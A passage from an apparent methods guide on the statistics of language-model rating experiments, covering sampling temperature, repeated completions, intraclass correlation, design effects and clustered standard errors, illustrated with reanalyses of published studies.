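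Raising the temperature can also move a model's mean away from the human mean. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average error of the mean rose from 0.904 points at T = 0.25 to 1.129 at T = 1.25, so some of the gain in human-like spread came with less accurate means.

*Modeling Subjectivity in Cognitive Appraisal with Language Models* acknowledges that anyone can raise the randomness of a model's output, so a spread that matches people's would not show that the model varies for the same reasons. Giving the model a description of the individual rater, with details such as age, education and personality, is a more direct way to produce human-like differences. This lowered the distance for Qwen2.5 7B from 1.078 to 0.958, about twice the improvement from the best temperature, but for Llama 3.1 8B only from 1.094 to 1.086.

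Anyone who tunes the temperature to human data should choose it before comparing conditions. Temperature also changes the gap between conditions, so choosing it afterwards would in effect let the researcher select the size of that gap.

### Lowering the temperature for steadier ratings

Researchers more often want to reduce variation. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to do this, partly because of the shift in the mean described earlier and partly because of an argument about variance.

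Miller imagines a true-or-false test in which, at T = 1, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The variance of a single score is then 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from the random draw of the answer. At T = 0 the draw adds no variance, but every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4.

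So with one answer per question, lowering the temperature does not reduce the total variance, which is 1/4 at both T = 0 and T = 1. At T = 1, the researcher can reduce the part that comes from the draw by collecting several answers per question. Six answers reduce the total variance to 1/12 + 1/36, or 1/9. For a test with 100 questions, the standard error of the mean falls from 0.050 to 0.033. At T = 0, extra answers are copies of the first, so the standard error stays at 0.050.

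In Miller's other example, where the expected score shifts, the variance between questions rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. The same happens to ratings. Two items with means of 4.4 and 4.6 at T = 1 may get a 4 and a 5 at T = 0, so the difference between them grows from 0.2 to 1.

The variance argument holds only if the questions are a sample from a larger set. If a researcher cares about only one scenario, differences between items don't matter, and T = 0 removes the random part of the error. But the other objection still applies, because the rating at T = 0 is the most probable rating, not the mean. Miller makes an exception for studies of how a model behaves at the lower temperature. If a company runs a screening tool at T = 0, ratings at T = 0 are the right ones to collect.

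Even then, the replies may not be identical. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined an open-source safety test from Japan's AI Safety Institute, in which one model grades another's answers as pass or fail. The program did not set a temperature for the grading model, so the provider applied its default of 1.0 without notice. For items near the boundary between pass and fail, the verdicts disagreed in up to about half of 20 identical runs.

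Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the variation in verdicts between repeated calls but didn't eliminate it. In Tamba's 690 calls to models from two providers, one or two of seven borderline items still got different verdicts, even with a setting that allows only the most probable token. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random draws, doesn't guarantee identical responses either. Google describes it only as a best effort.

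The usual explanation is that computers round the results of additions, so the order in which the hardware adds numbers can slightly change the logits. That order may depend on what other requests the machine is handling. A tiny change has little effect at T = 1, where it might move the probability of a 4 from 0.5001 to 0.4999, but at T = 0 the same change moves the rating by a whole point. The least stable ratings at T = 0 are therefore those where the model is evenly split, and studies of contested judgements are often about these ratings.

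### Models without a temperature setting

Researchers can no longer set the temperature on many current models. In early December 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* listed temperature, top-p and top-k (a limit on the number of tokens in the draw) as removed from the newest version of its API, the interface programs use to send requests to a model. Requests that set any of them in that version return an error. Earlier versions return the error only for Claude 4.7 and later models, and only if the value differs from the default, so researchers can still set the temperature on Claude Opus 4.6 by using an earlier version. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, the latest releases of its programming libraries use the new version by default, so a script that used to work may fail after an update.

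OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature and top-p settings, and any request for token probabilities, unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that level, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not.

Google's recent Flash models accept custom temperature values but ignore them, according to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* and *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash*.

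| Model | Can a researcher set the temperature? | Can the model rate without reasoning first? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes, through an earlier API version | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | No | Yes, at "high" effort or below |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 | No | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | Yes |

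For research, a temperature setting that has no effect is worse than one that returns an error. A researcher who ran Brousse and Radpour's temperature sweep on Gemini 3.7 Flash would find the same ratings at every temperature and might conclude that the model was certain of them. An easy check is to take a prompt whose answers vary at the default temperature and send it repeatedly at T = 0. If the answers vary as much as before, the setting has no effect.

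If a model's temperature is fixed but it can still rate without reasoning, counting its ratings over many completions can provide an estimate of their distribution at other temperatures. If the fixed temperature is 1 and 1,000 completions contain 600 fours and 400 fives, the formula gives shares of about 0.69 and 0.31 at T = 0.5. The method works better for lower temperatures than for higher ones. A rating with a true probability of 0.001 at T = 1 would make up about 3% of ratings at T = 2. But more than a third of the time, 1,000 completions at T = 1 will not include that rating, and the formula will then give it a probability of zero at every temperature.

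Where reasoning is always on, a researcher can only sample whole replies at the provider's temperature setting and count the ratings. These counts can support a claim about what API users will get, since those users cannot change the temperature either. However, the researcher cannot replicate an older study that used a temperature of 0.7 or test whether a gap depends on temperature.

Reasoning effort is still adjustable, but it is no substitute for temperature. It controls how much the model thinks before it answers, so changing it may alter the judgement itself as well as the spread. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a request that leaves the effort unset runs at "medium" on Claude Opus 5.5 and at "high" on Claude Opus 5. Comparing the two models at their defaults therefore varies both the model and the effort.

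Researchers can run models with public weights, such as Llama 3.3 70B and the Gemma 4 12B that Wu and Shi used, on their own machines. This still lets them read the probability of every rating, sample at any temperature and keep a copy of the model for later checks. Hosted models can be checked only for a limited time. Anthropic, for example, promises to keep Claude Opus 4.6 available only until February 5, 2027.

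## Repeated reviews of medical abstracts: how many observations there are

Requests to a language model cost so little that a single study can collect hundreds of thousands of answers. *Affiliation Bias in Peer Review of Abstracts by a Large Language Model* (von Wedel, Schmitt and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-3.5 favours authors from prestigious universities when it reviews medical abstracts. The study paired each of 30 abstracts with each of 30 universities, of which ChatGPT had listed ten as top-tier, ten as mid-tier and ten as low-tier. The researchers asked the model 250 times to accept or reject each of the 900 combinations, which gave 225,000 decisions.

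The model accepted 38.4% of submissions with a top-tier university, 37.5% with a mid-tier one and 36.7% with a low-tier one. The original analysis counted every decision as a separate observation, which makes even these small differences highly statistically significant. Gallo, Baiocchi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same data in *Establishing best practices in large language model research*, using a model that gives each abstract and each university its own random shift in the odds of acceptance. The table shows odds ratios, which are the odds of acceptance in one tier divided by the odds in the mid-tier, so 1 means no difference.

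| Compared with mid-tier | Every decision counted as independent | Allowing for abstract and university |
|---|---|---|
| Top-tier | 1.04 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.06), p < 0.001 | 1.07 (0.95 to 1.22), p = 0.27 |
| Low-tier | 0.97 (0.95 to 0.99), p = 0.002 | 0.94 (0.83 to 1.07), p = 0.36 |

The estimated effects did not shrink, but the intervals became about six times as wide and now include 1. Gallo and colleagues conclude that the data contain no evidence of bias.

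### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The explanation lies in how similar the repeated decisions were. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of all variance in the answers that lies between items rather than between completions of the same item. Gallo and colleagues estimated it at 0.69, with each combination of abstract and university as an item. (The answers here are accept or reject, but the arithmetic is the same for ratings.)

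Write the rating in completion k of item i as

y_ik = μ + u_i + e_ik

where μ is the mean over all items of this kind, u_i is the distance of item i's own mean from μ, and e_ik is the random deviation of one completion. If u has variance σ_b² and e has variance σ_w², then

ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Now take the mean of K ratings as an estimate of μ. If each rating came from a different item, its variance would be (σ_b² + σ_w²) / K. If all K ratings come from one item, they share the same u_i, which averaging cannot reduce, and the variance is σ_b² + σ_w² / K. The second variance divided by the first is the design effect:

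design effect = (K σ_b² + σ_w²) / (σ_b² + σ_w²) = 1 + (K − 1)ρ

Dividing K by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that K completions of one item are worth:

effective sample size = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.69, ten completions are equivalent to 1.39 independent observations and a hundred are equivalent to 1.44. As K grows, the effective sample size rises towards a limit of 1/ρ, or about 1.45. The 250 decisions on each combination almost reach that limit, so counting them as 250 independent observations inflates the sample size 173-fold.

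The correlation can stay high even when the prompt is varied instead of repeated word for word. Gallo and colleagues also calculated ρ for an earlier study of medical diagnosis that used five prompting strategies, and it was 0.73.

Other researchers have found similar or higher values. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open models judge whether an answer to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer, ten times per item at a temperature of 0.7. On the half-correct, half-incorrect part of their data, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, with no apparent relation to model size. Ten judgements were therefore equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), three models played each of 340 respondents and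 answered two survey questions ten times. For GPT-5.4-mini, ρ was 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on the other, while for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash it was 0.97 or 0.98 on both.

Intraclass correlations can also be lower. In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) asked four models to recommend estate agents, car sellers and insurance brokers, and recorded whether each reply named a person. The 20 replies to each prompt had an intraclass correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 replies were equivalent to 407 independent ones.

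The value of ρ depends on both the model and the set of items. Suppose a model's ratings of emotion have a variance of 1 within each item. If the items range from stones to humans and their means have a variance of 4, ρ is 0.8. If the items are all breeds of dog and their means have a variance of 0.25, ρ is 0.2, although the model is no less consistent. ρ also depends on temperature. In Miller's true-or-false test from the previous section, it is 1/3 at T = 1 and 1 at T = 0.

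### Which claims need the correction

Replying to a letter from Gallo and two colleagues, von Wedel and two co-authors suggested that repeated answers might count as independent samples, given the model's complexity and randomness. Whether they do depends on the claim being made, as with the cheetah question earlier.

Separate completions of a fixed prompt are independent draws from one distribution. 250 decisions by GPT-3.5 on one abstract from one university are therefore 250 observations of how often it accepts that abstract from that university, and the standard error of the acceptance rate is at most 3.2 percentage points. A broader claim about abstracts and universities of this kind depends on how many of each were sampled, which more completions don't increase.

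Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that a researcher has to look at the study design, rather than the correlation in the data, to decide which case applies. The clustering correction is right if the population of interest contains groups that the sample lacks, or if whole groups receive the same treatment. In one of their simulations, the sample included all 100 groups in the population, and treatment was randomly assigned to individuals. The standard error was 0.100 with the correction and 0.004 without it, and the smaller one was correct.

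By this standard, von Wedel and colleagues did establish a gap of 0.9 percentage points between the top and middle tiers for these 30 abstracts and 30 universities. The gap is more than three standard errors from zero, and the re-analysis does not change that. But a claim that the model favours top-tier universities applies to more universities than the ten that ChatGPT happened to list.

The re-analysis also does not show that GPT-3.5 is unbiased, because a modest advantage for top-tier universities remains possible. If an odds ratio of 1.07 corresponds to 0.9 points, the interval from 0.95 to 1.22 corresponds to roughly −0.7 to 2.6 points. *Prestige over merit* (2025), a later audit of a language model's peer reviews, found a clear penalty for low-prestige affiliations on manuscripts with identical content.

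### When both conditions use the same items

The design effect above applies to the mean of one condition. For a gap between two conditions, the design effect also depends on whether the conditions share their items. Vierron and Giraudeau (2009), in *Design effect in multicenter studies*, worked out the formulas for medical trials in which several hospitals recruit the patients. If each hospital's patients all receive the same treatment, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per hospital. If each hospital divides its patients equally between the treatments, the design effect is 1 − ρ, because the differences between hospitals cancel. The gap is then more precise than it would be with unrelated patients.

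The same holds for stories and completions. Suppose blame ratings have a total standard deviation of 2, ρ is 0.69, and a researcher collects 200 ratings per condition, ten for each of 20 stories.

| Design | Design effect | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Formula for 200 independent ratings per condition | 1 | 0.20 |
| Different stories in the two conditions | 7.21 | 0.54 |
| The same 20 stories in two versions | 0.31 | 0.11 |

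Writing each story in two versions makes the standard error almost five times smaller than using different stories. The last row assumes that the change in wording shifts every story's mean by the same amount. If the shift varies between stories, the standard error is larger.

Von Wedel and colleagues' study mixes the two designs. Every abstract appeared with all three tiers, so differences between abstracts cancel in the comparison, but each university belonged to only one tier. The correction was therefore milder than the 173-fold figure suggests. A design effect of 173 would multiply the standard error by 13, but the gap between the top and middle tiers went from about 3.6 standard errors to 1.1, so the standard error grew only about threefold relative to the gap. Most of the correlation of 0.69 must then come from the model accepting some abstracts much more readily than others, which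 has no bearing on bias.

For the same reason, Gallo and colleagues probably underestimate the study's power, its chance of detecting a true difference of five percentage points, when they put it at 33% instead of 100%. Their calculation treats the 300 combinations in each tier as unrelated to those in the other tiers, although all the tiers share the same abstracts. The interval in their re-analysis is narrow enough to exclude a five-point difference. They also recommend more abstracts, but adding universities would help more, because the remaining uncertainty in their statistical model comes mainly from having only ten universities per tier.

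### Analysing repeated completions

The simplest correct analysis averages the completions of each item and then treats the item means as the data. Miller warns against pooling all the answers to calculate one standard error, because answers to the same question are not independent draws from the wider set of questions. A mixed-effects model such as Gallo and colleagues' also accounts for this dependence, and it can handle more complicated designs. Another option is the bootstrap, which estimates a standard error by repeatedly resampling the data. Chandrahas's (2026) software library for comparing models, *evalci*, resamples whole items with all their completions.

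Sometimes the independent unit is larger than an item. If a study asks ten questions about each story, the answers share the story as well as the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of harmful behaviour in language models, groups each prompt with all its paraphrases and completions for this reason. Miller compared standard errors with and without such grouping on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. The ordinary standard error was 0.44 points, but the cluster-robust one, which allows for correlation within each passage, was 1.34.

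Cluster-robust standard errors are too small when there are few groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups. With 11 to 20 groups, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time gives one 8% to 12% of the time. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015) reports that an ordinary t-test on the group means works fairly well with few groups, so it is the safer choice for a study with 15 stories.

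### How many completions per item

In the present notation, Miller splits the variance as (σ_b² + σ_w² / K) / n. Once σ_w² / K is much smaller than σ_b², further completions hardly reduce the total, so there is little reason to keep repeating.

Using K completions per item instead of one cuts the variance by a fraction (1 − ρ)(1 − 1/K). The table compares Miller's figures for the true-or-false test with those for the correlation in the medical study.

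| Completions per item | Cut in variance, Miller's example (ρ = 1/3) | Cut in variance, ρ = 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 16% |
| 4 | 50% | 23% |
| 6 | 56% | 26% |
| Unlimited | 67% | 31% |

Doubling the number of items halves the variance whatever the value of ρ. When ρ is 0.69, that is a larger reduction than unlimited completions can achieve.

A small pilot can supply the two variances. Suppose a researcher has a model rate 20 items five times each. Within items, the ratings have an average variance of 0.9, calculated by dividing by K − 1 as usual. The 20 item means have a variance of 1.38. Part of that is noise, because means of five ratings would differ a little even if all the items had the same true mean. Subtracting this part gives

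σ_b² = 1.38 − 0.9/5 = 1.20

and ρ = 1.20 / (1.20 + 0.9) = 0.57. The subtraction matters most when the items really differ little. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, tested it on differences between two models on a mathematics test, with five answers per question. Without the subtraction, the estimated variance between questions was typically off by 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

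To get a standard error of 0.15 points for the mean over items of this kind, the researcher needs (1.20 + 0.9/K) / 0.15² items.

| Completions per item | Items needed | Completions in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | 94 |
| 3 | 67 | 201 |
| 8 | 59 | 472 |
| 100 | 54 | 5,400 |

Increasing the completions per item from one to eight reduces the number of items needed by 35, but a further increase to a hundred removes only five more. At eight completions, σ_w² / K is just under a tenth of σ_b², which is a reasonable reading of "much smaller". One completion per item needs the fewest requests, so repeating is worthwhile only because good items take time to write. If an item takes as much effort as c completions, the K that minimizes total effort is the square root of c(1 − ρ)/ρ. With c = 100 and the pilot's ρ, this K is about nine.

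Twenty items give only a rough estimate of σ_b². Rutterford and colleagues note that estimates of the intraclass correlation often have wide confidence intervals and that planning with a cautious value leads to larger studies. If the true σ_b² were 1.8, the plan with 59 items and eight completions would give a standard error of 0.18 instead of 0.15.

For a gap on shared items, the same calculation uses each item's gap instead of its mean. Repeating items then tends to help more, because much of the difference between items has cancelled. When Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions, the noise from sampling answers was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions, though all of these tests scored answers as right or wrong. In Miller's hypothetical example with 198 questions, the smallest difference the study would detect 80% of the time falls from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage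 points when it collects ten answers per question instead of one.

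## Attribution of mind: one hundred completions for each item

Repeating the same items works best when they all respond similarly to a change of condition. When their responses differ, the number of items limits a study's precision, even with a hundred completions of each. The study by Kim and colleagues that supplied the cheetah question illustrates this, because its supplement analyses the same ratings in two ways that give very different standard errors.

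Kim and colleagues tested whether the training that makes models refuse harmful requests also makes them attribute minds to fewer things. They used three small open models from 2024: Meta's Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Each model answered both unaltered and with its refusal behaviour removed.

Fifteen of the questions come from a psychological questionnaire about how readily people see minds in non-human things. Five are about technology, five about animals, and five about natural things such as the ocean. Kim and colleagues added three questions about chatbots, three about humans, five in which the model rates itself (such as "Are you sentient?", followed by a definition), and one about belief in God. Almost all the answers use the scale from 0 to 10. For the question about God, the model chooses one of four statements, and the researchers converted its choice to the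 same range.

The researchers collected 100 completions per question, model and condition at a temperature of 1, so the five questions about the model itself produced 3,000 ratings (5 questions × 3 models × 2 conditions × 100 completions). More than 99% of replies were valid in both conditions, so missing replies are unlikely to explain the results.

### Gaps by category and by model

The table shows how many points the mean rating rose when the refusal behaviour was gone. The first number in each cell comes from replies with reasoning before the rating, and the second from replies without it.

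| What the model rates | Questions | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 5 | 1.26 / 1.20 | 3.16 / 5.74 | 1.75 / 0.84 | 2.07 / 2.59 |
| Chatbots | 3 | 1.82 / 1.02 | 3.41 / 3.83 | 1.61 / 1.49 | 2.28 / 2.10 |
| Technology | 5 | 1.56 / 1.43 | 3.55 / 2.74 | 1.26 / 1.20 | 2.13 / 1.79 |
| Natural things | 5 | 1.42 / 1.38 | 4.11 / 3.89 | 1.41 / 1.14 | 2.32 / 2.14 |
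| Animals | 5 | 0.88 / 0.67 | 2.92 / 2.82 | 1.07 / 1.26 | 1.63 / 1.59 |
| Humans | 3 | 0.38 / 0.57 | 0.55 / 1.25 | 1.28 / −0.03 | 0.74 / 0.59 |
| Belief in God | 1 | 2.81 / 1.02 | 6.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.30 | 2.94 / 0.43 |

On average, ratings of animals, things and the models themselves rose by roughly two points, and ratings of humans by less than one. Kim and colleagues report that the pattern holds with and without reasoning. This is true of the averages, except for belief in God, but individual models can differ a lot between the two conditions. Without reasoning, Gemma 2 2B's self-rating gap nearly doubles, while Gemma 2 9B's halves. The gap for humans comes mostly from Gemma 2 9B when the models reason and mostly from Gemma 2 2B when they don't.

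### Two standard errors for the same gap

The main analysis in the March paper is a regression that gives each model and each question its own level and estimates one common gap. Its standard errors are cluster-robust, with one cluster for all the ratings that one model gave to one question. As a check, Kim and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model with a random intercept for each question. Here are both sets of standard errors for replies with reasoning.

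| What the model rates | Gap | Cluster-robust standard error | Random-intercept standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 2.065 | 0.286 | 0.063 |
| Chatbots | 2.281 | 0.300 | 0.074 |
| Technology | 2.131 | 0.319 | 0.058 |
| Natural things | 2.321 | 0.385 | 0.062 |
| Animals | 1.625 | 0.262 | 0.055 |
| Humans | 0.738 | 0.319 | 0.103 |

The gaps agree to three decimals, but this says little about whether either analysis is right. With almost equal numbers of completions everywhere, both methods calculate practically the same difference between two means. The standard errors differ by a factor of three to six. For most categories the gap is so large that this doesn't matter. For humans it decides the result, with p = .050 in the first analysis and q below .001 in the second. (A q-value is a p-value that allows for the number of tests in the table.)

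The cluster-robust figure is easy to reconstruct. These are the 15 gaps behind the self-rating result:

| Question about the model itself | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an agent? | 1.43 | 4.02 | 3.10 |
| Is it conscious? | 0.67 | 3.64 | 1.97 |
| Is it sentient? | 1.32 | 3.09 | 1.05 |
| Is it a person? | 1.01 | 1.73 | 0.74 |
| Does it have a soul? | 1.89 | 3.31 | 1.90 |

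The 15 gaps have a standard deviation of 1.10, and 1.10/√15 is 0.284, close to the published 0.286. In effect, the method reduces 3,000 ratings to these 15 gaps and measures how much they vary.

The random-intercept model works differently. Leaving out the term for differences between the three models, it adds the condition to the previous section's equation for a rating:

y_ik = μ + u_i + β · c + e_ik

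where c is 0 for the unaltered model and 1 for the altered one, and β is the gap. The random intercept u_i lets every item have its own level, so a question about souls can get higher ratings than one about personhood. But β has no subscript, which means that every item must rise by the same amount.

Suppose a study has two items with 100 completions each per condition, and the ratings of each item have a standard deviation of 1. One item's mean rating stays at 1 in both conditions and the other's rises from 5 to 9, so the mean gap is 2. A random-intercept model fits a rise of 2 to both items, which is 2 too many for the first and 2 too few for the second. It treats these errors as random noise in the completions, which averages out over 200 ratings per condition. The resulting standard error is about 0.14, which makes the gap about 14 standard errors wide. But the standard error calculated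 from the two item gaps, 0 and 4, is 2, and these data can't show whether a third item would rise at all.

The same thing happened to the self-ratings. About 1,500 independent ratings per condition, with a standard deviation of 1.7, would give the standard error of 0.063. That standard error is reasonable for a claim about exactly these five questions and three models, but it doesn't account for how much results might differ on other questions.

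The repair is to add a random slope b_i, which lets items differ in how they respond to the condition:

y_ik = μ + u_i + (β + b_i) · c + e_ik

The variance of the slopes b_i, here τ², measures the item-by-condition variation. *Using Multilevel Mediation Model to Measure the Contribution of Beliefs*, a study of how people predict their own learning, warns that leaving out such slopes can create a spurious effect of condition. Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, recommends slopes for factors that vary within items whenever a design has several observations per item and condition. Barr's rule is for tests of interactions, but the same reasoning applies to a simple gap between conditions. Slope variance can't be separated from random error when there is only one observation in each condition, but Kim and colleagues had a hundred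 completions, so they could have estimated the slopes.

Random slopes reduce false positives but may increase false negatives, according to *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension*. They also need enough items. *Asymmetrical cross–linguistic semantic activation in Portuguese–English–Chinese trilinguals*, which reports a word-recognition experiment with 24 items per translation direction, left them out because the models that included them gave unstable variances. Five questions are far fewer than 24. The simpler t-test on group means from the previous section, applied to one gap per item, accounts for the same variation.

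In the July follow-up, *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026), some items changed much more than others. The models rated their belief in 13 supernatural things from 0 to 3. With refusal behaviour removed, belief in witches rose by 0.73 points and belief in the Loch Ness monster by 0.10. One table gives the mean rise as 0.43, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.45. A t-test on the 13 published differences gives an interval from 0.31 to 0.55, more than five times as wide.

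### Nine clusters, or three

The questions about humans form nine clusters, three questions for each of three models, and so do the questions about chatbots. The human gap of 0.738 is 2.31 times its cluster-robust standard error. If that standard error were exactly right, the p-value would be 0.02. The published p-value of .050 matches a t-distribution with 8 degrees of freedom, one less than the number of clusters. This distribution allows for the error in estimating the standard error from nine clusters.

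That allowance may be too small. According to *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022), the t-distribution used here requires extremely strong assumptions and can be misleading when there are few clusters or the clusters differ greatly.

Both conditions apply to the human ratings. The standard error of the human gap is 0.027 for Llama 3 8B and 0.848 for Gemma 2 9B, although both models answered the same three questions. For Gemma 2 9B this implies a standard deviation of about 1.5 points between the three gaps. For example, one question might have risen by three points and the other two by less than half a point. Standard errors based on only three gaps also vary widely by chance. If the gaps are normally distributed, 95% of such standard errors will fall between 16% and 192% of the true value, compared with 52% to 148% for nine gaps.

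Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, notes that researchers often start to worry below about 20 clusters, though there is no fixed cutoff. Lin suggests also checking results with bias-corrected standard errors or the wild cluster bootstrap. This bootstrap usually fits a model that assumes no effect, repeatedly flips the signs of the residuals in randomly chosen clusters, and records how often the result is at least as large as the observed one. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against standard confidence intervals, including clustered ones, for any evaluation with fewer than a few hundred data points. None of these methods adds information, and a p-value of .050 from nine clusters is too unreliable to count as evidence for or against an effect on ratings of humans.

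More seriously, the clusters aren't independent. Cluster-robust methods allow any pattern of correlation within a cluster but assume none between clusters (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022, *Cluster-Robust Inference*). Here each model accounts for five clusters, and Gemma 2 2B has the largest gap on all five questions. Differences between the models' averages account for 57% of the variation among the 15 self-rating gaps, and those between the questions' averages account for 28%.

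The independent unit depends on the claim, as in the study of medical abstracts. The next table gives the standard error of the self-rating gap for three claims, calculated from the published gaps.

| Claim about | Independent units | Standard error | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| These five questions and these three models | 3,000 completions | 0.06 | 1.94 to 2.17 |
| Similar questions, put to these three models | 5 questions | 0.28 | 1.28 to 2.84 |
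| These five questions, put to similar models | 3 models | 0.57 | −0.39 to 4.50 |

The top row is close to the random-intercept result. The second row shows that the effect very probably extends to other questions about the model's own mind, provided the five questions tested are a fair sample of them.

All three tested models moved in the same direction, but three are too few to generalize from, so the interval for other models includes zero. A sign test on three models can give a p-value no lower than 0.25, because three fair coins all land the same way a quarter of the time. Lin advises treating results from fewer than five models as descriptive and not generalizing beyond the models in the study.

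*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) also provides direct evidence that models vary widely on questions like these. It gave 45 questionnaires designed for humans to 50 models and found that one dimension accounted for much of the difference between them. Human raters linked that dimension to items about inner life and to how socially desirable an answer is. Results from two Gemma models and one Llama model can't establish how removing refusal behaviour would affect models elsewhere on that dimension.

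### A standard error of zero

Belief in God is a single question, so the analysis has only three clusters, one per model. The March paper reports a gap of 2.94 points with a standard error of 0.28 and a p-value below .001. This standard error can't have been clustered by model, because the three models' gaps are 2.81, 6.00 and 0.00, which give a standard error of 1.73 and p = 0.23. The same applies to each separate question about the self. For agency, the published standard error is 0.16, but the three models' gaps imply 0.76. The July paper states that its single-question results use an ordinary robust standard error, without clustering.

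For Gemma 2 9B, the gap and its standard error are both exactly zero. All its replies in both conditions must have been the same, because any variation would have produced a standard error above zero. The table has a dash in place of the q-value because dividing zero by zero gives no test statistic.

As with Llama's identical ratings of ability, zero variance does not prove that a model would always give the same answer. After 100 identical answers, another answer could still have a probability of 3%, enough to move the mean by 0.3 points if it lay at the far end of the range. Changing the format can reveal such variation. Without reasoning, for example, Gemma 2 9B has a gap of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.17. Gemma 2 2B shows the opposite pattern, with a six-point gap when it uses reasoning and no gap when it doesn't.

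The July paper uses a six-point scale for its questions about God. Gemma 2 2B averages 5.00 in every condition, while the other two models' averages rise when their refusal behaviour is removed. The average over the three models still rises (p < .001). Researchers should report results like this separately for each model, since an average of two rises and no change describes none of the models well.

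### The July results and the human sample

The July paper uses the same three models and adds a third condition, in which the researchers shifted the models' self-description towards being conscious. It gives mean ratings as well as gaps. The human figures come from 500 US residents who in 2023 answered the questions about animals, technology, nature and chatbots, but not those about humans.

| What they rate | People | Models, unaltered | Refusal behaviour removed | Self-description shifted |
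|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | – | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 |
| Chatbots | 2.57 | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 |
| Technology | 1.86 | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 |
| Natural things | 2.36 | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 |
| Animals | 6.25 | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 |
| Humans | – | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 |

The rise for humans is no longer close to significant in the July supplement's regression, at 0.49 points (interval −0.53 to 1.50, p = .302). In March, with reasoning, Gemma 2 9B had the largest human gap, at 1.28 points. In July its gap is 0.05, and Gemma 2 2B has the largest, at 1.32. The July pattern looks more like the March results without reasoning. The random-intercept analysis, with its interval from 0.54 to 0.94, did not reveal how much the human result depended on the details.

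The self-rating gap is more robust, at 2.57 points. Its interval, 1.19 to 3.95, is more than twice as wide as in the March clustered analysis because the three models now differ more. Averaged over the five questions, Gemma 2 2B rises by 5.9 points, Llama 3 8B by 1.3 and Gemma 2 9B by 0.8. Most of Gemma 2 9B's rise comes from agency, and on the other four questions it moves by less than half a point.

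In the unaltered condition, the models' averages for chatbots, technology and natural things are very close to the human ones. This closeness disappears when the models stand separately:

| What they rate | People | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 2.57 | 5.65 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Technology | 1.86 | 4.84 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Natural things | 2.36 | 5.73 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
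| Animals | 6.25 | 6.23 | 3.02 | 2.92 |

No model is within a point of the human mean for chatbots, technology or natural things. Llama 3 8B is far above it and the two Gemma models are below it, so the average falls in between. For animals, Llama 3 8B matches people almost exactly. The July paper's discussion describes safety-trained models as systematically attributing less mind than people do to animals, chatbots, technology and nature. Its averages support this only for animals, where the shortfall comes entirely from the two Gemma models.

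The unaltered models rate humans 5.1 points higher than technology, which includes televisions and cars. After their self-description is shifted, the difference is 0.3, and they rate everything from mountains to people at about 7. Kim and colleagues read the rise as a broad recovery of mind attribution, but it could also be a general drift towards high numbers, whatever the question. They could test this by having the models rate properties that have nothing to do with minds, such as how durable a robot is. They did use such questions as a control in an analysis of the models' internal workings, but they report no ratings for them. Some of the rise in self-ratings is also to be expected, because they chose the strength of the shift by its effect on other questions about the model's own consciousness.

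### More completions or more items

The previous section's formula for the variance of a mean needs two changes for a gap between conditions. The variance between items becomes τ², the variance of their true gaps, and the sampling term doubles, because each item's gap is the difference of two means. With Q items, K completions of each in both conditions and a variance of σ² among the ratings of one item, this gives

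variance of the mean gap = τ²/Q + 2σ²/(QK)

Miller uses the same formula, in a slightly more general form, to work out how many questions a comparison of two models needs. With τ² = 1 and σ² = 4 it gives these standard errors:

| Items | Completions per item and condition | Completions in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.46 |
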